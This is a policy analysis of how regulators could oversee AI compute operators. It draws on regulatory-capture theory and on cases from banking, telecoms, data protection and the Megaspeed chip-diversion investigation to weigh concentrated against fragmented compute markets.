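xAI had no air-pollution permit for the gas turbines at Colossus, its data center in Memphis. The county health department held that turbines didn't need one if they stayed in the same place for less than a year. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group that opposed the turbines, photographed 35 of them from the air, with a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts. On July 2 the county issued a permit for 15, about a year after Colossus began training models.

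In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency issued new standards for turbines, which confirmed, according to press reports, that portable ones need permits too. xAI had meanwhile used the same approach just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data centre. Mississippi approved a permit for 41 turbines there in March. In April the NAACP, a civil-rights organization, sued the company over turbines that had run without a permit.

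xAI and its turbines were easy to find, and nearby residents could hear the turbines. Officials could have shut them down while considering the permit, but local leaders wanted the investment and the tax revenue. Once the site was running, closing it would have cost both the city and the company more. A permit gives officials much more control before construction than after it, and a company that builds in four months leaves them little time to use that control.

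### Competition for data centres

Officials in other places have similar reasons to be lenient. More than 30 American states offer tax breaks for data centres. Virginia's sales tax exemption cost it $928 million in the 2023 financial year, according to the legislature's auditors. A state that gives up this much revenue to attract operators is unlikely to be the first to demand that they inspect their tenants' work, because they could build their next data centre in another state.

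States can also attach conditions to a tax break, and already use them to require a minimum investment or number of jobs. A state could add a duty to register and keep customer records. A state that did this alone would risk losing business to other states, but a national rule would remove that risk. The American hardware rule also applies abroad, so an operator that leaves Malaysia for another foreign country still needs a licence to supply the same Chinese customers.

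Competition matters most for sites that nobody has built yet. Training work can go almost anywhere with cheap power, because a delay of a fraction of a second makes little difference to a developer on another continent. An operator serving users in a particular city has more reason to stay nearby.

### Ireland's data-protection authority

When many large companies choose the same country, its regulator can become a bottleneck for everyone else. Under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the authority in the country of its main European establishment. For Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and TikTok, that country is Ireland. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which had about 30 staff in 2014, became the lead regulator of most of the world's largest internet companies for some 450 million people.

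As supporters of concentration expect, the arrangement made the companies easy to find and let a single authority get to know them well. But cases were slow. The Austrian campaign group noyb complained about Facebook and Instagram on the day the law took effect in May 2018, and the commission announced its decisions in January 2023. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, another campaign group, calculated in 2021 that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved, a figure the commission disputed.

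Other countries' authorities can object to a draft decision, and their joint board can then overrule it. In 2021 the Irish commission proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, but imposed €225 million after the board's ruling. In 2023 the commission didn't intend to fine Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States. The board required a fine, and the commission imposed €1.2 billion, the largest under the law. A shortage of staff could explain the commission's delays, but not why it proposed a smaller fine or none.

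The EU has since changed its approach. Under its 2022 law on online platforms, the European Commission itself supervises the largest ones, and from April 2027 new rules will set deadlines for cross-border data-protection cases. The same risk exists for compute. Several hyperscalers run their European business from Ireland, so a law that left supervision to the home country would again give much of the work to Irish regulators.

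BIS could itself become a bottleneck. It now has to consider licences for non-American operators in five countries and for data centres around the world with large Chinese customers, on top of enforcement work that already stretches its staff. Data centres that served such customers before the rule have until February 17, 2027 to obtain a licence, so BIS has 90 days to decide on all of them.

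## The power large operators have over regulators

Ireland's experience with Meta suggests that the traits that make a large firm easy to supervise can also make it hard to overrule. A firm that can pay for a compliance department can also pay for lobbyists and years of litigation. Officials who deal with a firm every week learn its business, and may come to see problems the way its managers do. If the firm has enough customers, punishing it severely would hurt many people who did nothing wrong.

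Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. It can happen without bribery if an agency depends on a firm for information or fears what would happen if the firm closed.

### Why a few firms organize more easily

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups find it easier to act together. If lobbyists defeat a rule, every firm in the industry benefits, including those that paid nothing, so each firm would rather let the others pay. Suppose a rule would cost an industry V, a firm would bear a share s of that, and a campaign certain to defeat the rule costs c. The firm will pay for the whole campaign itself if

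s × V > c

Suppose a rule would cost all compute operators a total of $500 million a year, split in proportion to their size, and a $10 million campaign would block it. With five equal operators, each would save $100 million a year, so any one of them would pay for the campaign alone. With 500 equal operators, each would save only $1 million, so none would pay for it alone, and someone would have to collect the money from at least ten of them.

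The advantage is smaller when a rule costs each firm a fixed amount. An operator that defeats a $5 million compliance programme saves $5 million whether it has four rivals or 499. But five operators could still agree informally to share the cost of opposing the rule, while 500 would need an organization to collect from those that didn't pay.

Olson thought business had so much political power for its small numbers because most industries contained only a few firms, which could organize easily. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Business as a whole was too large to organize well. The National Association of Manufacturers had thousands of members, but about 5% of them paid half its costs, and it often failed to stop laws it opposed. By this reasoning, hyperscalers should have more influence over narrow technical rules about compute than over questions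 that divide the whole country.

The economist George Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, listed what an industry would want from the state: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, limits on substitute products and fixed prices. Politicians supply these in return for votes and money, and most voters lose too little from any one favour to find out about it. He concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not let any new major airline start since 1938. Stigler expected more concentrated industries to spend more on lobbying, for Olson's reason, but called this only a plausible conjecture.

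The evidence for both theories is mixed. Stigler found that American states set stricter weight limits on trucks where railways ran shorter routes and so competed with trucks more directly. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that states with long rail routes may just have fewer people, which makes heavy trucks less dangerous. Within about a decade of Stigler's article, the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking and adopted environmental rules that industry opposed.

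*New Evidence for the Theory of Groups* (Drope and Hansen, 2009) tested Olson's prediction with data on trade association lobbying in 1999 and 2000, and found that more concentrated industries were more likely to have politically active associations. Results from studies of individual firms are less clear, and *The Logic of Private and Collective Action* (2005) calls the empirical support for Olson's argument poor in business politics, where the argument should work best.

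Large numbers of small firms can also lobby effectively. When the United States limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest received 3.8%. Stigler thought that small firms generally do better in politics than in the market. In 2010, car dealers, who number in the thousands and operate in every congressional district, won an exemption from the new federal consumer finance regulator. The small phone companies that got two extra years to authenticate calls also had associations to argue for them.

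Small compute operators would probably have less success than the dealers, because they have fewer votes behind them. A data centre employs few people once it is running. But the operators' landlords, builders and lenders might lobby alongside them.

### HSBC and the fear of prosecuting a large bank

In December 2012 the British bank HSBC admitted that it had broken American money-laundering and sanctions laws. Mexican and Colombian drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through its American subsidiary, which had too few compliance staff and had classed Mexico as an ordinary risk. HSBC agreed to pay about $1.92 billion. The Justice Department prosecuted no executives, and under a five-year "deferred prosecution agreement" it filed charges against the bank but agreed not to pursue them if the bank kept its promises.

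*Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, used internal Treasury emails to reconstruct the decision not to prosecute HSBC. The Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended prosecution by early September 2012. Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, then wrote to the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury that prosecuting a bank like HSBC could spread financial trouble. American bank regulators said a conviction would oblige them to consider revoking HSBC's US charter. British regulators warned that even the threat of revocation could cause a global disaster.

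On November 7 the attorney general, Eric Holder, joined a meeting at which his department offered HSBC the agreement. Officials called the terms "take-it-or-leave-it" and wanted a public announcement within a week. The bank negotiated for another month and won changes. For example, the first draft required an executive whose unit failed on compliance to lose the entire year's bonus. The final version applied only to senior executives and made the penalty optional.

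The report is a partisan document about the other party's administration, and the full committee did not adopt it. The emails record only what Treasury officials heard about the Justice Department's thinking. But Holder's testimony to the Senate in March 2013 supports the same conclusion. According to American Banker's *Transcript*, he said that some institutions had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because a criminal charge might damage the national or even the world economy. He added that he was not talking about HSBC. In May, according to Breslow's *Eric Holder Backtracks Remarks on Too Big to Jail* (2013), he told the House that no bank was above the law.

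Nobody in the American government seems to have known how much harm prosecuting HSBC would do. The Justice Department asked the Treasury, which replied that it couldn't offer a meaningful assessment. Later cases suggest that officials had been too cautious. Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to American charges in 2014, and five more large banks did so in 2015. Regulators had arranged for the banks to keep operating, and no financial panic followed. The bank's size doesn't explain why no HSBC employee went on trial, since convicting a manager would not have threatened the bank's charter.

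HSBC's offence was failing to check its customers, and a compute operator could be punished for the same failure under a know-your-customer rule. Before closing a large operator as a penalty, officials would have to consider every hospital and bank that uses its cloud. They could more easily close a neocloud with one tenant.

### Banks too big to fail

Investors may also expect a government to rescue a large bank, and so lend to it at a lower interest rate than its finances justify. The bank then has less to lose from taking risks. Economists estimate this reduction in rates by comparing the rates that large and small banks pay, or by comparing the rate a bank pays with the rate expected given its chance of default.

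Before the financial crisis, large banks' borrowing advantage was probably small. Goldman Sachs' *Measuring the 'Too Big to Fail' Effect on Bond Pricing* estimated it at 0.06 percentage points for the six largest American banks from 1999 to mid-2007, or $600,000 a year on each $1 billion of bonds. Goldman is itself one of the largest American banks, so it had an interest in a low figure. The paper also found that the advantage grew sharply in the crisis and became a disadvantage for most of 2011 and 2012. GAO, Congress's auditor, found a similar pattern with 42 models. The Roosevelt Institute's *Two Opposing Methods Tell Us the Too Big To Fail Subsidy Has Collapsed* summarizes these results as showing a large subsidy around the crisis and almost none by 2013.

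*The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) found that market prices now imply a much lower chance of a bailout for the largest American banks. At the same risk of insolvency, these banks' costs of borrowing from investors were about 170% higher after the 2008 crisis than before. Reforms since then have included higher capital requirements and plans to make creditors bear a failing bank's losses. *Did Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms Work Globally?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2020) reports that the subsidy large banks get from expected bailouts fell internationally, though one related measure of risk did not decline in Canada or Europe.

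Regulators can therefore reduce the advantages of size if they sustain the effort. EDHEC's *Still Too Big to Fail?* notes that it remains uncertain whether governments would let a large bank's creditors lose money. In 2023 the United States protected every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank, which was far smaller than the banks in these studies.

### Seven years of limits on Wells Fargo

The Federal Reserve can also enforce a costly penalty against a very large bank. In 2016 the public learned that Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and more scandals followed. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. The order, announced in *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), required better risk management and oversight by the directors, each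 of whom had to sign it. The bank also agreed to replace four directors within the year.

A Federal Reserve order capped Wells Fargo's assets at $1.95 trillion (Axios, *Fed temporarily lifts Wells Fargo's growth restrictions*, 2020). Levitt, in *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment*, reports that some of the bank's leaders had flown to Washington to argue against the cap and failed, and that they then expected to finish the required work in about a year. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025, after an outside review of the changes and its own assessment (Federal Reserve, 2025), and ended the rest of the order in March 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

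By one estimate, the cap cost Wells Fargo about $36 billion in profits, nearly 19 times what HSBC paid. That estimate assumes the bank would otherwise have grown as fast as its main rivals, which it might not have done under such poor management. Other banks still took notice. When Citigroup's chief executive gave a vague answer in October 2024 about whether her bank had a secret cap, its shares fell 5% before she could deny it.

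The cap avoided the problem that prosecutors faced with HSBC. Wells Fargo could keep taking deposits and making loans, so the Federal Reserve didn't have to fear a panic. The penalty also grew each year and wouldn't end until the bank proved that it had fixed its problems, so the Federal Reserve could wait.

Wells Fargo did win one concession because of its importance. In April 2020 it said publicly that the cap prevented it from making more emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic. The Federal Reserve then stopped counting these loans towards the cap, but required the bank to give up its benefits from them (Federal Reserve, 2020).

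A similar limit would hurt a compute operator much faster. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. At that rate, an operator that held a quarter of the stock and could not add to its own would hold only a twelfth a year later. Its customers could keep using the chips it already had. Regulators could check its purchases against chipmakers' sales records, though they would also have to count rented capacity. The American government has no general power to impose such a cap, so Congress would have to grant it that power.

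### What one telephone company hid from its regulators

For most of the twentieth century AT&T ran the Bell System, which served about four-fifths of American telephones. It owned most local phone companies, the long-distance network, the laboratory that designed the equipment, and Western Electric, which manufactured it. The states regulated local service and the FCC regulated calls between states.

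Regulators wanted cheap local telephone service, so they had AT&T charge more for long-distance calls and use the money to cover some local costs. Dealing with one company was useful because they could arrange this with one set of accounts and one group of executives. The arrangement, along with rising incomes, helped raise the share of households with a telephone from less than half in 1945 to more than 90% by 1980.

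Regulators needed to know the company's costs to set its prices. Under the usual method, a phone company could collect revenue of

R = C + r × B

where C is its running costs, B is the value of its equipment and r is the return that the regulator allows on it. Suppose Western Electric sold a local Bell company switches worth $100 million for $120 million, and r was 8%. AT&T would gain $20 million at the factory, and the local company could charge callers another $1.6 million a year in profit, as well as the extra depreciation.

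To prevent this, officials had to know what the switches should have cost. Western Electric sold almost entirely to Bell companies, which bought almost everything from it, so there was no ordinary market price. AT&T produced studies in which Western's prices were lower than other manufacturers', and these may have been right, but they relied on AT&T's own data. In December 1971 the FCC dropped an inquiry into AT&T's costs and Western's prices because it lacked the staff to investigate even a single firm, and it reopened the inquiry only after protests.

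The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974 for using its control of local networks to obstruct competitors such as MCI, a new long-distance company. In 1981 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, urged the government to drop the case because the military relied on AT&T's network. The Justice Department continued, and in January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local companies. Judge Harold Greene, who approved the settlement, cited testimony from two former heads of the FCC bureau that regulated AT&T, who both said the commission had never been able to enforce the law effectively against the company.

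In 1984, AT&T's local telephone companies were split into seven separate regional ones. Regulators could then compare them and ask why one charged more than another or took longer to connect a competitor. When some of the seven began to merge in the 1990s, the FCC warned that it was losing these comparisons, but it approved the mergers with conditions.

Some of the benefits of concentration therefore disappear when only one firm is left. With five hyperscalers, a compute regulator could compare them and ask why one refuses far fewer suspicious customers than the other four. The regulator would have more trouble judging what Google's own chips cost or how Google divides them between its businesses, because Google designs the chips and uses many of them itself.

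### Lobbying and election money

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent roughly $80 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to their disclosures. Meta spent the most, about $26 million. The total is about a third of what Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security to run all its export controls in 2026, but well under a hundredth of a percent of the companies' revenue. The total covers lobbying on every subject, including taxes and privacy, and leaves out state lobbying and money for think tanks.

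AI companies and investors also put money into elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025, mainly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. By February 2026, Meta had committed $65 million to groups active in state elections. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These donors agree much less than Olson's model of a shared interest would suggest, and most of the money came from donors that don't run data centres.

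The clearest example of proposed duties on compute operators being dropped comes from California. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of very large clusters to identify any customer renting enough compute to train a frontier model, and to be able to shut down that customer's work. Google and Meta lobbied against the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans but doesn't impose those duties on operators.

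It is hard to say how much the companies caused this. Most of the argument over SB 1047 concerned developers' liability, and smaller firms, investors and some members of Congress also opposed the bill. Newsom objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. The operators' duties may have failed with the rest of the bill without anyone opposing them specifically.

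The AI diffusion rule affected operators more directly. Oracle and Nvidia attacked it in January 2025. The next month Microsoft's Brad Smith asked the Trump administration to change it, partly because it put friendly countries in a second tier. The administration gave the same reason when it abandoned the rule in May. The companies plausibly influenced that decision, but this isn't proven. Some of those countries' governments had made the same complaint, and the administration had its own reasons to reverse a Biden policy.

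Large operators have also lost political fights. In 2025 lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta supported a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Olson expected an industry to do worse on broad public questions like this one.

### One fault, many customers

Concentration also creates a technical risk. On October 20, 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted thousands of companies' services, including Snapchat, the messaging app Signal and several British banks, for about 15 hours. Amazon traced the fault to the automated system that updates the network addresses of a widely used database. Two copies of a program worked on the same records at once, and the slower one replaced a new set of addresses with an old one, which a clean-up process then deleted. Other software could no longer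 find the database, and the failure spread to services that relied on it. Nine days later, a faulty configuration change in Microsoft's cloud disrupted airlines, shops and Microsoft's own products.

Suppose each operator is out of service one day in a thousand. If one operator runs everything, all compute is down on that day. If five equal operators fail independently, the chance that at least three are down on any given day is about one in 100 million. On average, the same amount of computing is lost in both cases, but customers of five operators can sometimes move urgent work to one that is still running.

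Operators that use the same products can fail at the same time. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers that belonged to many separate organizations. Most neoclouds use Nvidia's chips and software, so a flaw in either could affect hundreds of operators at once. Splitting up the hyperscalers would protect against mistakes like Amazon's but not against flaws in products that many operators share.

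Outages also show what a regulator would risk by closing a large operator. An order to switch off a whole region of Amazon's cloud would cause the same disruption as the fault in Virginia, possibly for longer, and the operator's lawyers would argue this in court. A regulator could make a more believable threat if it had the power to order the operator to drop a single customer or stop adding chips.

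### Ways to resist capture

Moss and Carpenter argue in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that regulatory capture varies in degree and kind between agencies, and that researchers should study how to prevent it. Regulators have tried several methods, with uneven results.

Regulators can move staff between firms before the staff grow too close to any of them. In 2009 the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its examiners had missed so much before the financial crisis. He reported that they deferred to the banks, and one employee told him that capture set in within weeks. The danger is greater when a few firms each have a dedicated team. In a laboratory game by the economist Klaus Abbink, regularly changing which official a firm dealt with reduced bribery substantially. More realistic evidence comes from state-chartered American banks, many of which federal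 and state examiners take turns examining. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found in 2014 that the federal examiners lowered ratings about twice as often as the state ones. A bank's rating depends partly on who examines it, and alternating examiners keeps the more lenient agency from setting every rating. But changing teams can also lose knowledge about a firm, as happened when Silicon Valley Bank passed to a new team.

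Independent audits can help if the firm doesn't choose and pay the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors hired by the factories reported that 7% of factories broke a limit on smoke and dust. The true figure was 59%. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment, published in 2013, that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. In the American chemical industry, where outside certification had no clear effect, firms chose and paid their certifiers. A compute regulator could charge operators a fee and hire the auditors itself, which would be easy to organize for five companies.

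Publishing inspection findings makes it harder for a regulator to quietly go easy on a firm. Matthew Johnson found in 2020 that a single press release from the American workplace-safety agency about a large penalty reduced violations at similar workplaces nearby by 73%, a result that would otherwise have taken about 210 inspections. Those were mostly local employers reacting to local news, so the effect on a hyperscaler could be smaller. The regulator would also have to keep some details of data-centre security secret.

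Competition law can reduce a firm's power directly, but it is slow. AT&T was broken up ten years after the government sued it. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020 and won a ruling in 2024 that the company had an illegal monopoly. In September 2025 the judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. The government also has to prove harm to competition in these cases, and showing that a company has influence over its regulator is not enough to do that.

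Regulators could keep most of the benefits of concentration even if the large operators were broken up. If the exponent of 0.6 that relates supervisory work to size in banking also held for compute, splitting each of the five hyperscalers in two would add about a third to the work of supervising them. The ten operators would still be easy to find, and closing any one would do less damage.

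## Overseeing a fragmented compute market

Ten large operators would be far easier to supervise than hundreds that each held a fraction of a percent of the world's compute. The market could become that fragmented in several ways without any government planning it.

### How frontier compute could spread out

The growth of neoclouds is the most direct way the compute market fragments, and buyers outside Nvidia's "Hyperscale" category already account for 44% of the company's data-centre revenue. But a new operator doesn't always add new compute for a regulator to watch. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers. The regulator then has to supervise two firms for the same chips, and the neocloud may not know who is using them.

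Governments are also paying for national clouds. *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* (James, 2026) reports that Noetra, a state-backed company in Japan, is working with Nvidia on a 140-megawatt site with 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips. A regulator will easily find a site that its own government helped to plan, but the government may be reluctant to punish a project it has backed.

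Official support doesn't guarantee good conduct. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reports that American officials suspect a key company in Thailand's national AI effort of helping smuggle billions of dollars' worth of servers to China. Prosecutors had described such a scheme without naming the company.

On rental marketplaces such as Vast.ai, anyone from a hobbyist to a data centre can rent out chips by the hour. The marketplace handles every rental, so a regulator could get records from it without contacting each owner. Brokers who buy and resell capacity privately are harder to track. Ho (2026), in *Middlemen emerge as ASEAN's No. 2 AI compute buyers*, ranks middlemen second among South-East Asia's buyers of AI compute.

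Developers could also train a model across sites with different owners. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step, which requires much faster connections than the internet provides. When training is spread across sites, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends the others a compressed summary of how its copy has changed. The sites merge these summaries and continue training.

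The largest run of this kind with published details appears to be Covenant-72B, which the developer Covenant AI described in March 2026. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave during training. The model has 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. A standard estimate counts six operations for each parameter and token:

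6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³

Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Covenant-72B therefore used about a thousandth of the compute of a frontier run from the year before, and probably an even smaller fraction of one from 2026. Its training compute was also about a twentieth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

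The gap between scattered training runs and frontier runs may narrow. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest scattered runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown about fivefold a year. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years. But fast growth was easy because the early scattered runs were tiny. A scattered run at frontier scale would need hundreds of thousands of chips, and all their owners would have to take part.

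Large companies already link their own data centres. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, describes networking that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing because a single data centre can't power and cool the biggest clusters. When one company owns all the sites, a regulator can still get its information from that one operator. In a run spread across several operators, like Covenant-72B, each might see only a customer using a modest amount of compute, and the regulator would need to find whoever coordinates the work.

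### If most neoclouds fail

The market could also become more concentrated if weaker neoclouds merge or sell themselves, as GlobalData expects. They have to keep borrowing to replace their chips, while the hyperscalers can pay for new ones out of profits from other businesses. Something similar happened in American telecoms around 2001, when many new local phone companies went bankrupt after borrowing heavily to build networks.

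When a compute operator fails, the effect on market concentration depends on who gets its chips. If a hyperscaler buys a failed neocloud with 29,000 chips, the regulator has one fewer firm to supervise. If lenders seize the chips and sell them in lots of 1,000, the regulator may have to find 29 new operators, none of which would appear in the chipmaker's original sales records.

A neocloud may also be hardest to supervise just before it fails, when compliance staff are an easy cost to cut. Its records of past customers could be lost when it closes unless a rule requires it to give them to the regulator.

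### The cost of covering 95% of compute

To illustrate how much supervision a fragmented market might need, suppose five equal firms hold 71% of the world's compute, as the hyperscalers together did at the end of 2025, and 200 equal firms hold the rest. The 200 is an assumption, because nobody has a full count. Each large firm then has 14.2% of the total, and each small one has 0.145%.

Supervising the five large operators covers 71% of compute. To reach 95%, the regulator needs another 24 percentage points. Each small firm adds only 0.145 points, so the regulator has to add 166 of them, for a total of 171 firms.

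In the estimates from American banking, the work of supervising a firm grows with its size to the power of about 0.6. Measuring each firm's size as its percentage of world compute gives

5 × 14.2^0.6 ≈ 24.6 for the five large firms

166 × 0.145^0.6 ≈ 52.1 for the 166 small firms

Overseeing the extra 24 percentage points takes about 2.1 times as much work as overseeing the first 71. If the five large firms required 30 officials, all 171 firms would require about 94.

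The table varies the number of small firms, using a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents.

| Small firms sharing 29% | H100-equivalents each | Firms to supervise for 95% | Extra work, relative to the first 71% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 290,000 | 22 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 116,000 | 47 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 29,000 | 171 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 5,800 | 833 | 4.0 |
| 20,000 | 290 | 16,557 | 13 |

Ten times as many small firms means about 2.5 times as much extra work. The amount also depends on the exponent relating work to firm size. With 200 small firms, the extra work is three times the original amount if the exponent is 0.52, but about equal to it if the exponent is 0.76. If work grew in proportion to size, the extra would be only a third of the original amount.

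The result also depends heavily on the small firms being the same size. Suppose 20 of the 200 held 24 of the 29 percentage points. The regulator could then reach 95% by supervising 25 firms, and the extra work would be 0.9 times the original amount. The real market is probably closer to this, since SpaceX and CoreWeave are far larger than a typical reseller. A regulator should find out how the 29% is divided before hiring staff to supervise 171 firms.

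Some of the world's compute may be out of a regulator's reach. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies hold just over 5% of it, so an American agency with no access to them would cover just under 95% even if it supervised every other operator.

The coverage a regulator needs depends on the rule's purpose. Each of the 200 small firms, with 29,000 H100s running at 40% of their top 16-bit speed, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 100 days. That is a large enough training run to have required a report under President Biden's 2023 executive order. A firm with 290 H100s would need more than 25 years to do the same, so it would matter mainly to a regulator looking for places where stolen models are being run.

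None of this includes the cost of finding the firms or investigating violations. An official at the Bureau of Industry and Security has called enforcement "a zero-sum game", because opening one investigation means not opening another.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips in South-East Asia, is the best-known case of a newer operator under suspicion. The company, a spinoff of a Chinese gaming company, was called 7Road International until March 2023. Thairath Online reported from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data that Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that Bloomberg called it the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia.

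American investigators want to know whether Megaspeed sent restricted chips to China. Its customers included China's Alibaba, which could legally rent chips outside China at the time.

A joint statement from the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) gives the official timeline. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. BIS agents checked Megaspeed's operation in person that month and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

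Singapore had begun its own inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations about servers. The Ministry of Home Affairs (2026) explained in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* that companies had exported the servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and that police were investigating whether the servers then went elsewhere. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, but they warned her for knowingly giving them inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

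Megaspeed kept obtaining Nvidia chips after Nvidia stopped selling to it. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's finding, based on Malaysian trade records, that the company imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025. Nvidia says its ban has been in place since June 2025. Megaspeed could have bought the chips from a server maker or distributor, so the imports don't show that Nvidia broke the ban. Bloomberg also found that the count Nvidia had given American officials of Megaspeed's purchases through hardware partners was 50,000 chips too low.

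On November 23, 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies, including an Alibaba subsidiary, on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. American firms now need a licence to supply them, which BIS will normally refuse. The rule cites a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't state that any diversion occurred.

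Megaspeed responded to the investigations on November 12. Its chairman, Tan Yong Pong, said the company took its obligations under American export law "extremely seriously" and had cooperated with BIS inspections (Cheong, 2026, *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*). The law firm hired for the review would also count Megaspeed's chips. Alibaba has denied that its subsidiary diverted any chips in breach of American rules.

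Reuters later reviewed 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, which recorded about $13.3 billion of deals involving Nvidia hardware. That total includes deposits, amendments and overlapping agreements, so it is not the value of completed sales. According to *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the documents contain no evidence that hardware reached China and don't name the people who used the computing power. No agency or court has publicly found that Megaspeed sent chips to China.

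### Whether size was the problem

Megaspeed had 136,000 chips, more than half of them from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. If the rest were about as fast as H100s, its total was at least 220,000 H100-equivalents. That was around 1% of the world's compute at the end of 2025 and more than seven times the holding of each small firm in the example. SpaceX's AI business was heading for 1.44 million chips, about ten times as many as Megaspeed, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026).

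In other ways it looked like a tiny firm. Its only director on record was Tan, whose whereabouts are unclear, according to Liang. When journalists visited the registered address of its parent company, Swiftdata, they found an interior design firm. CoreWeave is also a neocloud, but it is publicly traded and has to publish audited accounts.

American officials had more difficulty acting against Megaspeed than finding it. They noticed it within about two years of its change of name, but blacklisted it at least 22 months after opening their investigation, partly because the evidence was in several countries. Singapore's police wanted information about Supermicro, the American server supplier, and say they received little help from the company or American authorities despite repeated requests. Singapore also doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, so its police were investigating different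 offences.

Disagreement in Washington may have added to the delay, and having fewer operators to watch wouldn't have resolved that disagreement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four departments had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months but that Commerce controlled the decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*).

Megaspeed's low public profile probably mattered. A hyperscaler accused of diverting chips would have faced questions from shareholders, journalists and customers about where the chips were. Megaspeed faced few such questions until the New York Times investigated it in October 2025, and much of the later attention was about Alice Huang's relationship with Nvidia's chief executive. A regulator that ranked operators only by number of chips would have put Megaspeed near the top, but it would still have had to work out who controlled the company.

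### Four industries compared

The other industries give some idea of how small compute operators might behave and how regulators could respond.

| Industry | Number of firms | What officials controlled | How small firms behaved | How regulators adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 112 large groups and about 2,000 smaller banks in the euro area | Risks to depositors and the financial system | In the United States, they became riskier when examiners spent less time on them | The European Central Bank supervises the large groups and national authorities supervise the rest |
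| Telecoms | About 11,000 American phone companies | Illegal calls and false caller ID | A changing group of small internet phone companies carried many illegal calls, and some returned under new names | Phone companies may accept calls directly only from companies on a register |
| Chemicals | A few large CFC producers, then possibly 20 to 80 illegal plants | Production and trade of CFCs | Illegal plants hid from inspectors, and some moved regularly | China restricted a raw material and stepped up inspections, and treaty members expanded air monitoring |
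| Compute | Five hyperscalers and an unknown number of others | Chinese companies' access to advanced chips | Some operators are under suspicion, but nobody has measured how common violations are | BIS gave duties to chip exporters and data centres as well as licensing sales |

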